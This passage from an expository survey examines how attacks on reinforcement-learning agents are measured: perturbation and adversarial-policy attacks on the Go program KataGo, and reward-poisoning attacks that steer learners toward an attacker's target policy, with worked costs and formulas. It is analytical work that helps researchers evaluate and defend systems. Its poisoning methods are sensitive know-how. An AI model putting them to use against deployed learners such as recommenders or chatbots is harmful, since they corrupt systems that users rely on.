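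Small samples also limit what we can conclude from the Pong attacks. Attacks 1 and 2 differ by 0.69 points, and Li and colleagues report averages over three tests without a measure of spread. If single games varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would take about 420 games per attack for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that published comparisons of Atari agents often used too few training runs to support their rankings. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. Studies of attacks should adopt the intervals. The interquartile mean suits them less well because it discards the results of a few networks that fail completely, and those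 failures may be the most important finding.

An average score can also hide differences between single episodes. The unattacked Pong agent of Li and colleagues averages 17.91. If an attack lowers that average to −9.38, the agent might be losing every game by about nine points, or it might be losing 70% of its games by the full 21 points and playing the rest as well as before. The software of Mohan and colleagues can distinguish these cases by computing the average of the worst few per cent of episodes, but their published results give only the area under the mean return. With 120 episodes at each attack size, the worst 5% would be six episodes.

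## Go programs: when a changed move is a worse move

Atari agents collect points throughout a game, so a bad decision soon shows in the score. In Go, the only reward is a win or a loss at the end of a game that often runs to 300 moves. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

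Policy deviation is a poor measure of damage in Go because many moves are often equally good. On an empty board the four corners are equivalent by symmetry, so an attack that shifts a program's first stone from one corner to another changes its decision without weakening its position. Comparing the true values of the two moves would show whether an attack did damage, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to compute those values. Researchers have instead either had a stronger program judge each move or played the games out and counted the wins.

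### A stronger program as the judge

The best Go programs combine a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations. Its length is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. With one visit, the program chooses its move using only the network's outputs.

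In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where they make no difference, usually inside territory that one side already controls. They then looked for cases where the extra stones made a program misjudge the position or play a losing move. They used KataGo, the strongest of the programs they tested, to check these cases, with 800 visits per move.

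Let $s$ be the original position and $s'$ the altered one. The tested program estimates the win chance of the player to move as $v(s)$, and the examiner estimates it as $V(s)$. Two positions are equivalent if the same player is to move and $|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1$. A value attack succeeds if the program is right about the original position and wrong about an equivalent one:

$$|v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge\eta.$$

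Lan and colleagues set the threshold $\eta$ at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

A policy attack has to make the program choose a bad move. Let $a$ be the program's move in $s$, $a'$ its move in $s'$, and $Q(s,a)$ the examiner's estimate of the win chance after move $a$. The conditions are

$$|Q(s,a)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge\eta,$$

and, so that human players can check the result more easily, $a$ must still be good in $s'$ and $a'$ must already have been bad in $s$:

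$$|Q(s',a)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |Q(s,a')-V(s)|\ge\eta.$$

The difference $Q(s',a')-V(s')$ is the advantage from the performance difference lemma, with the examiner's estimates in place of the true values. If the examiner estimates the player's chance of winning at 90% in the altered position and 25% after the program's move, the drop of 0.65 counts at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Drops below the threshold never count, even though a program could turn a won game into a lost one with two moves that each lower its chance of winning by 0.4.

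Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of four programs, without search, on 99 games played by professionals and earlier Go programs. The table gives the share of games in which the attack succeeded with at most two extra stones.

| | KataGo | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo | CGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value attack, η = 0.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Value attack, η = 0.7 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 100% |
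| Policy attack, η = 0.5 | 92% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Policy attack, η = 0.7 | 82% | 93% | 88% | 89% |

KataGo beats Leela Zero more than 99% of the time when both use 800 visits, but its win estimates were easier to corrupt than Leela Zero's at the 0.7 threshold. KataGo's choice of moves was the hardest to corrupt.

These figures are shares of games, and a game counts as a success if it contains even one vulnerable position. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions. For policy attacks on KataGo at the lower threshold, the search tested about 128,000 of them per game and succeeded about once per 140,000 tries. Almost every game therefore contains a position where two pointless stones lead to a losing blunder, but pointless stones very rarely have that effect. The result also depends on the games. In 20 games where one side was far weaker than the other, Lan and colleagues found that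 policy attacks with one stone always failed, probably because the winner was too obvious.

Search made KataGo harder to fool. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the policy attack succeeded every time against the network alone and 13 times (68%) against KataGo with 50 search visits. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for that 68% runs from about 46% to 85%. The abstract gives a rate of 58% for losing moves at 50 visits, but the detailed results list that rate under value attacks.

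### When the judge is wrong

The examiner was KataGo itself with more search, so it could share the tested program's blind spots. Suppose a position is worth 0.9 because of one killing move, and after two extra stones the examiner overlooks that move too and estimates 0.3. The positions would then fail the test of equivalence, and a real blunder would go uncounted. Lan and colleagues therefore gave the examiner a hint. They made it play its best move from the original position, $a_s^*$, in the altered one, and took the higher of the two estimates:

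$$V(s')\leftarrow\max\big(V(s'),\ 1-V(T(s',a_s^*))\big).$$

Here $T(s',a_s^*)$ is the position after that move. The opponent is then to move, so the player's chance is one minus the examiner's estimate.

The hint helps only if the examiner had already found the right move. It also can't prevent false successes, because an attack that searches a hundred thousand positions for one where the program and the examiner disagree will find the examiner's own rare mistakes too.

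Lan and colleagues showed a random sample of 100 successful attacks to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after more thought. They could confirm every losing move made by a network without search, but only 70% of those made by programs with search. For the other 30%, the only evidence of damage is the examiner's evaluation.

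Giving the examiner much more search may not make it reliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) took five games that KataGo had lost while searching with a million visits per move. A Go expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. Given a billion visits in each of those positions, KataGo chose a losing move every time. It had lost these games by between 97.5 and 189.5 points, according to the game records on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. An examiner with the same blind spot would rate the losing moves as sound and detect no damage.

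Researchers still rely on examiners of this kind. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, includes twenty Go positions checked by repeated KataGo searches. The paper describes this check as "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play".

It is also unclear whether anyone could carry out the attack. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find bad positions but not steer a program into them, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can put stones on the board for both sides could simply make the program resign. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the extra stones look like a poor move that KataGo has just played. This seems to account for part of the effect, since the success rate of one-stone policy attacks fell from 84% to 58% when Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two orders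 of the same moves.

### Opponents trained to win

Wang and colleagues' attacker could affect KataGo only by playing legal moves against it. They trained the attacker, a smaller network, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Such an attacker is an adversarial policy, and the measure of damage is its win rate against a fixed victim at a stated amount of search.

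Counting wins needs no examiner, but it needs a scoring rule, and the first attacker started a dispute about the rule used. A game ends when both players pass. This attacker claimed one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, then passed too early, while those stones still kept its territory from counting under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Lan and colleagues dismissed the result for that reason, and a commenter on the forum post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* made the same objection, though he later called the situation less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and that they had configured it to play by them.

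They also barred KataGo from passing early, after which the attacker lost every game, and trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This one lures KataGo into building a group of stones that loops round and joins up with itself, then surrounds and captures the whole loop. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick works under human rules as well, and against the original KataGo without the ban on passing:

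| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo already plays far better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but their figure for KataGo was a minimum, so the true share could be lower. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later revised the share to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

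### Why playing strength was a poor guide

The attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games on a public server.

According to Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, the attacker should almost never beat KataGo. An opponent $D$ points weaker should win with probability $1/(1+10^{D/400})$. Wang and colleagues put Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, at 2,068 points above GNU Go, an old program ranked 10 to 11 kyu. The attacker ranks below GNU Go and KataGo above Lee Sedol, so the attacker should win less than once in 140,000 games, but it won 97 in 100. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails here, because KataGo beats professionals and amateurs beat the attacker, yet the attacker beats KataGo.

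KataGo apparently never learned to tell when a loop of stones is in danger. Loops are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo learned by playing against itself. When both players are copies of the same network, neither punishes a mistake that both make. The weakness was still surprising, because an idealized form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in games like Go as skill increases.

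Each mistake affects a program's rating according to how often ordinary opponents provoke it, so a blunder that comes up once in a million games has almost no effect. The attacker makes that blunder come up in nearly every game. In terms of the performance difference lemma, the attacker changes the state probabilities but not the victim's policy.

The quantity that does describe the worst case is exploitability:

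$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi)=w^*-\min_\mu w(\pi,\mu),$$

where $w(\pi,\mu)$ is the win rate of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$, and $w^*$ is the win rate that a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. If the players alternate colours and draws are impossible, $w^*$ is ½. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. As with the Atari attacks, the measured damage is a lower bound, but here it is close to the maximum.

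Humans can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the server. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from such results that the programs shouldn't be called superhuman. That conclusion depends on whether "superhuman" means better than humans on average or better against every opponent.

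### Attacking the defended programs again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Testing with the old attacker alone would have made the problem look solved.

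Tseng and colleagues studied this pattern with three defences. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on more positions with loops. They trained another version over nine rounds, alternating between training the attacker and the defender. They also built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, because KataGo's developer suspected that the old type evaluated groups of stones too locally. They then trained new attackers against each program.

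| Program | New attacker's win rate (program's visits) | Attacker's share of program's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

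All but one of these attackers capture loops. The exception, in the top row, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones under a rule against repeating positions.

The amount of search can change which attacker looks more dangerous. Against the program with nine rounds of training, the attacker that took less compute to train wins 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the other attacker still wins 59%. Programs are harder to compare when they faced different attackers. KataGo lost more often in May 2024 than in December 2023 at the same number of visits, but the later attacker may have been stronger, and the extra training may still have helped.

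Defence also weakened play. The program that went through nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022 when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues propose to measure robustness by the least compute that can produce a successful attacker:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\text{compute}(\mu): w(\mu,\pi)\ge 1-p\},$$

where the attacker $\mu$ may use no more search per move than the victim. Every attack anyone finds gives only an upper limit on this minimum, since a cheaper one may exist.

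They also propose a standard based on human skill. A program fails if an ordinary human player could take over at some point and reliably get a better result. None of the defended programs passes, because an amateur can see the threat to the loop and prevent it. A human judge is weaker than the program but doesn't share its blind spot, although this test can only catch mistakes that humans understand.

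ResTNet, a hybrid of the two network types that another group published in 2024, is a partial exception among defences. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions with loops. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the amount of computation needed to train attackers and presents MADRID, a method that searches, without training anything, for settings in which an agent fails. This takes less computation, but, as with the extra stones of Lan and colleagues, finding a bad setting is easier than finding an opponent who can bring it about.

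### What a win rate leaves out

Go gives no reward for a larger margin, so a loss by half a point counts the same as a loss by 150, and the win rate is the right measure of value. The margins do show how heavily KataGo lost. *Adversarial policies in Go* has eight sample games against KataGo with ten million visits. The attacker won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It either captures a huge group or loses badly, so the average margin of about 43 points in its favour is not close to the result of any of the eight games.

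The attacker's compute as a share of the victim's is an incomplete measure of effort. It depends on how much compute the victim's training used, and the share is 467% for the vision transformer because that program was trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's figure also includes the training of all the earlier networks it was developed from. The attacker that beat KataGo in May 2024 took 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of those were spent on an earlier attacker. Someone who already had that earlier attacker would need only 293 more, or 0.7% of KataGo's training. A strong human player who has studied the trick needs no training compute.

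Losing at Go is harmless, but Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. Their result is good evidence that a policy can perform superbly on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit almost every time it tries. But a win rate counts every loss equally, so it can't measure how bad a failure would be in settings where some mistakes are much worse than others.

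Even for KataGo, the rate of losses to a trained attacker may not measure the harm that matters to users. Many players use the program to analyse their own games. They will probably never meet a trained attacker, but an estimated 99% chance of winning in a lost position could mislead them. The value attacks of Lan and colleagues measure the error in that estimate.

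## Poisoned rewards: reaching the attacker's chosen policy, and what it costs

The Go attackers exploited a weakness that KataGo already had, but an attacker who alters rewards during training can teach the agent a behaviour of their choice. Researchers measure how closely the agent follows the attacker's target policy and how much the attacker had to change the rewards. Neither measure is a value loss, and an attack can do very well on both whether the agent's true performance drops a lot or hardly at all.

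Reward poisoning is most realistic where users supply the rewards. A recommender system may learn from clicks, and a chatbot may learn from the mood of users' replies. A user who answers every friendly message with anger poisons the chatbot's rewards.

### Rewriting a stored data set

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked a learner that works from a fixed set of records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates the environment from the records and computes the best policy for that estimate. The attacker can read everything but rewrites only the rewards, changing the original list $r^0$ into a list $r$ that solves

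$$\min_r\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } s \text{ and all } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy, $Q$ is the action value that the learner will compute from the altered rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the lowest-cost solution. A solution exists for every target policy, so success is guaranteed and only the cost needs to be measured.

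The smallest example has two states and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, the discount is 0.9, and the data set has one record for each state-action pair. The attacker wants the agent always to move, with a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this is to swap the rewards, which alters each of the four records by 1. The size of this attack is 4 if we add up the changes, 2 by the Euclidean norm that Ma and colleagues used, and 1 if we count only the largest change. Half of the Euclidean size is due to the margin, because making the target only just optimal would take a change of barely more than 1. The true value of the agent's policy falls from 10 to 0, the lowest possible, and none of the three measures reflects this.

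The choice of norm also decides how the cost depends on the size of the data set. Let $G$ be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. With $T$ records and at least $n$ for every action in every state, the cheapest attack costs between

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,G\,n^{1/\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the two-state example, $G$ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The upper bound grows in proportion to $T$ if we add up the changes ($\alpha=1$) and to $\sqrt T$ if we use the Euclidean norm. It doesn't grow with $T$ if we take only the largest change. Costs can therefore be compared only if each is reported with its norm and the number of records.

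Ma and colleagues also attacked a simulated vehicle that should drive to the origin of a plane. Their changes to the rewards in 400 records had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves. Dividing both by $\sqrt{400}$ gives a typical change of about 0.04 to a typical reward of 5.6. The learned policy matched the target policy in every printed digit, and the vehicle headed for a point one unit from the origin. The true reward for standing there is −0.5 per time step, compared with 0 at the origin. Matching the target policy with tiny reward changes did only modest damage here, but it could do far more if the target policy parked the vehicle somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway line.

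### Agents that learn while they act

An agent that learns online may never settle on one policy, so nobody can check a finished result against the target. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, therefore averaged over the whole run:

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\big[a_t\ne\pi^\dagger(s_t)\big],\qquad \text{AvgCost}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big|\hat r_t-r_t\big|.$$

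The first measure is the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy. In the version that adds up the changes, the second measure is the average difference between the reward shown to the agent, $\hat r_t$, and the true reward, $r_t$. A good attack drives both towards zero as training goes on.

That is possible because a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step tends to zero. If the attacker shows it a world in which the target policy is best, it will discover that policy and follow it nearly always. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the number of departures from the policy is at most roughly the learner's regret in the poisoned world divided by the margin, so a more efficient learner adopts the attacker's policy sooner.

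They also let the attacker alter the transitions instead of the rewards, which is harder. In their four-state test environment, an attack on the rewards could always make the target policy best, but an attack on the transitions could not do so when the required margin exceeded 0.85.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates one entry after each reward. The paper defines the attack cost as the number of rounds in which the table does not yet favour the target policy, and proves four thresholds on $\Delta$. It computes these thresholds for a row of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the agent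 to bump into the wall at the left-hand end.

| Limit on each change | What follows | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The agent eventually learns the true optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | An attack with a fixed rule succeeds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | An attack that adapts to the agent succeeds quickly | 1 |

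The second and third thresholds are $\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}G$ and $\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}G$, where $G$ is again the largest shortfall of the target action, this time without a margin. Their ratio depends only on the discount. It is 19 with $\gamma=0.9$, which agrees with the table, and would be 199 with $\gamma=0.99$. Between the two thresholds, the theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed, and this range is widest for agents that plan far ahead. In simulations every attack worked at a limit of 0.1, which is below both Δ₃ and Δ₄, so an attacker can succeed with smaller changes than the theorems require to guarantee success.

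The last two rows of the table compare a non-adaptive attack with an adaptive one. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker changes the reward by a fixed rule that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, the change also depends on the agent's current table, and the attacker can lead the agent to the states where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. In 100,000 rounds, the agent was off target for an average of 9,430 rounds under the non-adaptive attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one.

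That comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the first attack had a limit of 0.2 and the second a limit of 1. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. A fairer comparison used rows of 3 to 12 states and gave every attack the same limit of 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for random exploration to take the agent to every state, which may take extremely long in a long row.

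Counting rounds also leaves out how much the attacker changed the rewards. A limit of 1 is ten times the usual penalty for a move. An attacker who kept altering every reward forever would also get the same count as one who stopped after 30 rounds.

### One run scored with two rewards

A learner with two actions and no states is enough to show how these measures relate. Action A gives an average reward of 1.0, and action B gives 0.5. The attacker wants the learner to choose B, so it changes the reward to 0.4 whenever the learner takes A and leaves the rewards for B unchanged. Suppose the learner takes A in 100 of 10,000 rounds and B in the other 9,900.

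| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | 100 × (1.0 − 0.4) | 60 |
| Regret, scored with the rewards shown | 100 × (0.5 − 0.4) | 10 |
| Regret, scored with the true rewards | 9,900 × (1.0 − 0.5) | 4,950 |

Measured by the poisoned rewards, the learner did almost perfectly. Its only regret came from the 100 rounds in which it tried A, which was the right choice under the true rewards. Its true regret is 495 times as large. We therefore can't interpret a report that an algorithm "kept its regret low under attack" until we know which rewards the researchers used to calculate regret. The attack succeeds because low regret under the poisoned rewards limits how often the learner departs from the target policy. Dividing the observed regret of 10 by the margin of 0.1 gives the 100 departures, as in the bound of Rakhsha and colleagues.

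A hybrid regret is also easy to compute by accident. Someone who knows that the best action gives a reward of 1.0 but has only the poisoned log would subtract the logged total, 4,990, from 10,000 and get 5,010, which is the true regret plus the attack cost.

Longer training increases the damage per unit of attack cost. Many standard learners try an inferior-looking action a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of time, so in a million rounds this learner would try A about 150 times. The attack cost would rise from 60 to 90, and the true regret from 4,950 to about 499,900.

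An attacker who wants to minimize the total change to the rewards should also lower A's reward further. Standard learners need a number of tries roughly proportional to $1/g^2$ to tell apart two actions whose rewards differ by $g$. Showing 0 instead of 0.4 raises the apparent difference from 0.1 to 0.5, so the learner gives up on A after about 4 tries instead of 100. The total change falls to about 4, but the largest single change rises from 0.6 to 1.0, which may make the attack easier to notice if the victim looks for unusual rewards.

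The attacker can instead spread the change over both actions, showing 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. No single reward then moves by more than 0.3, so the largest change is half that of the original attack. But the attacker now changes the reward by 0.3 in every round, including rounds in which the learner does what the attacker wants, so the total change is 3,000 instead of 60. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. The attacks that needed the smallest changes against an agent planning from a fixed model needed a total change that kept growing in proportion to time against a learning agent. They avoided this by leaving the rewards of target actions unchanged.

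Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule of this kind against neural networks. An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives the altered reward as

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the action taken and the target action. With separate actions, $d$ is 1 for every wrong action and 0 for the right one, so the two-action example is this attack with $\Delta=0.6$. For a robot whose actions are continuous forces, the penalty shrinks as the robot gets closer to the target action, which gives the learner a consistent direction to follow.

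### When a target is too expensive

If an attacker can nearly always succeed by changing the rewards enough, the useful question is which target policies can be reached with limited changes. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) answers this question for linear Markov decision processes. In these, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each action $a$ in each state $s$. The reward at decision $h$ is a weighted sum of the features, $r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

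Let $\delta_{t,h}$ be the amount by which the attacker changes the reward at decision $h$ of episode $t$. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ decisions each, the attack cost adds up the sizes of these changes:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\delta_{t,h}|.$$

A quantity is sublinear in $T$ if it becomes negligible compared with $T$ as training gets longer. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack has a sublinear total cost and makes the learner follow the target in all but a sublinear number of episodes. This must hold with high probability in every state that the target policy visits. Because the definition requires both conditions, it excludes attacks that reach the target but have the same cost in every episode indefinitely, as well as low-cost attacks that fail to make the learner follow the target.

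To decide whether an environment is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues solve a convex program. It looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that make the target policy best by the largest possible gap $\epsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
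& \lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d,
\end{aligned}$$

for every decision $h$, every state $s$ that the target policy visits, and every other action $a$. The first line demands that the target action beat all others by at least $\epsilon$. The second keeps the true reward for target actions, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner complies. The third limits the size of the false rewards.

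By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*>0$. If the gap is positive, a learner loses at least $\epsilon^*$ in apparent reward each time it departs from the target. A no-regret learner therefore departs only a sublinear number of times, and the attacker changes rewards only when it does. If the gap is zero or negative, no permitted set of false weights makes the target strictly best, and the paper calls the environment "intrinsically robust".

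Which case applies depends on the features. If each action in the two-action example has its own weight, the attacker can lower A's reward without changing B's, and the gap is positive. If instead both rewards come from a single weight $\theta=1$, with a feature of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the attacker must leave $\theta$ at 1 to keep B's reward at 0.5. A's reward then stays at 1.0, and the gap is −0.5. A learner that fits a single weight may receive a reward of 0.4 for A and lower its estimate of $\theta$, but for any positive estimate, A's estimated reward is still twice B's. To make B look better, the attacker would have to push the estimate below zero, and each unaltered reward of 0.5 for B pulls it back up.

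Robustness in this sense does not protect every learner. An environment is attackable only if an attack can succeed against every no-regret learner, so one learner that resists is enough to make the environment robust. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that relies on the linear features. The attack with a cost of 60 would still succeed against a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each action, even in the single-weight environment with a gap of −0.5. Operators can rely on the result only if their learner uses the same features.

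The theorem and the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues also lead to different conclusions in some cases, because one study counts the rounds off target and the other measures the total change in reward. The two-action example has no future to consider, so $\gamma=0$ and the threshold Δ₃ is 0.25. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 can therefore succeed by showing rewards of 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. This attack leaves few rounds off target, but the total change in reward grows linearly with the number of rounds because the attacker alters B's reward in every round. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write that their program recovers the earlier threshold, with a gap of $\tfrac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta-\Delta_3)$, which is 0.1 here. But reaching that gap requires raising B's reward, which the second constraint forbids. With B fixed at 0.5, the attacker can lower A only to 0.7, and the gap is −0.2.

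A sublinear cost can still be large. For an attacker who doesn't know the environment and has to estimate it, the paper proves that, under several conditions, the cost grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, ten times as many episodes multiply the bound by about 5.6 instead of 10. The average cost per episode shrinks, but slowly, and the bound doesn't establish how large the total cost is after a training run of ordinary length.

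### Testing the prediction on simulated machines

Few real tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network method, CTRL, to learn features in which four standard tasks look approximately linear. The learning is partly random, so each run gives different features. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, and ran the attack on each set for up to 20,000 episodes. Because the same task appears in both classes, the label applies to the learned features rather than to the task itself. They warn that guarantees may not carry over to the original environment.

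They obtained each target policy by training an agent on an altered reward. The first of their two success metrics, M1, concerns the cost. It fits a straight line $g(t)$ to the cumulative cost $C_t$ over the first 500 episodes, extends the line to the end, and takes the sign of the total difference:

$$M_1=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=m}^{T}\big(g(t)-C_t\big)\Big),\qquad m=500.$$

A positive sign counts as sublinear growth. The second metric, M2, is whether the trained agent shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of cases in which each metric matched the program's prediction.

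| Task | Behaviour that counts as success for the attacker | Attackable: M1, M2 | Robust: M1, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid with a goal | Never reaches the goal | 100%, 98% | 100%, 93% |
| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | Average speed is backwards | 100%, 100% | 94%, 91% |
| MountainCar, a car between two hills | Average position is on the side of the wrong hill | 100%, 98% | 92%, 88% |
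| Pendulum | Average angle is within 5° of 90° | 100%, 97% | 95%, 93% |

The paper's plots measure closeness to the target as the Euclidean distance between the weights of the victim's network and the target policy's network. The researchers based M2 on behaviour instead because this distance was volatile, and because a learner only approximates the target policy even when the attack works. A more basic problem with weight distance is that two networks can have the same neurons in a different order, which makes their actions identical even though their weights are far apart. Comparing action probabilities would avoid this problem, but the researchers rejected one such measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because it took too much computation.

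Behavioural tests measure what an attacker would want to know, but some of them are easy to pass by accident. An agent that has learned nothing may also fail to reach the goal in FrozenLake, and a robot that slides slowly backwards has a negative average speed. The pendulum test is much harder to pass this way. The other tests need a baseline showing what share of unattacked or randomly acting agents pass.

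M1 is a weaker test than its name suggests, because it detects only that the attack cost per episode has fallen since the start. Suppose this cost is 10 for the first 500 episodes and 5 for every episode after that. The cumulative cost stays below the extended line, so M1 indicates sublinear growth even though the cumulative cost grows linearly.

In MountainCar, 12 of 100 agents learned the target behaviour although the program had classed their environments as robust. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows an attacker to succeed at linear cost. Only a case with both the target behaviour and sublinear cost would contradict it. M1 showed sublinear cost in only 8 of the 100 cases, so at most 8 could contradict the theorem, and the table doesn't show whether any of those 8 are among the 12 that learned the behaviour. The same reasoning gives at most 6 for Half-Cheetah, 5 for Pendulum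 and none for FrozenLake, so the prediction did better than the M2 column suggests.

An attack can badly damage an agent's performance without making it follow the attacker's chosen policy. If a cheetah robot stands still for the whole episode, M2 counts the attack as a failure because the robot did not run backwards, even though it also failed at its intended task. The true return would show this damage, but neither metric uses it.

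A further test added noise to the reward weights of artificial environments and recorded whether the program still gave the same answer. When the gap was clearly above or below zero, at least 98% of answers stayed the same at every noise level. When the gap was between −0.1 and 0.1, the share fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest level, little better than chance. Even small amounts of noise in the features often changed the answer. This is a serious limitation in practice, because features have to be estimated outside artificial environments.

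### Attacks without a target

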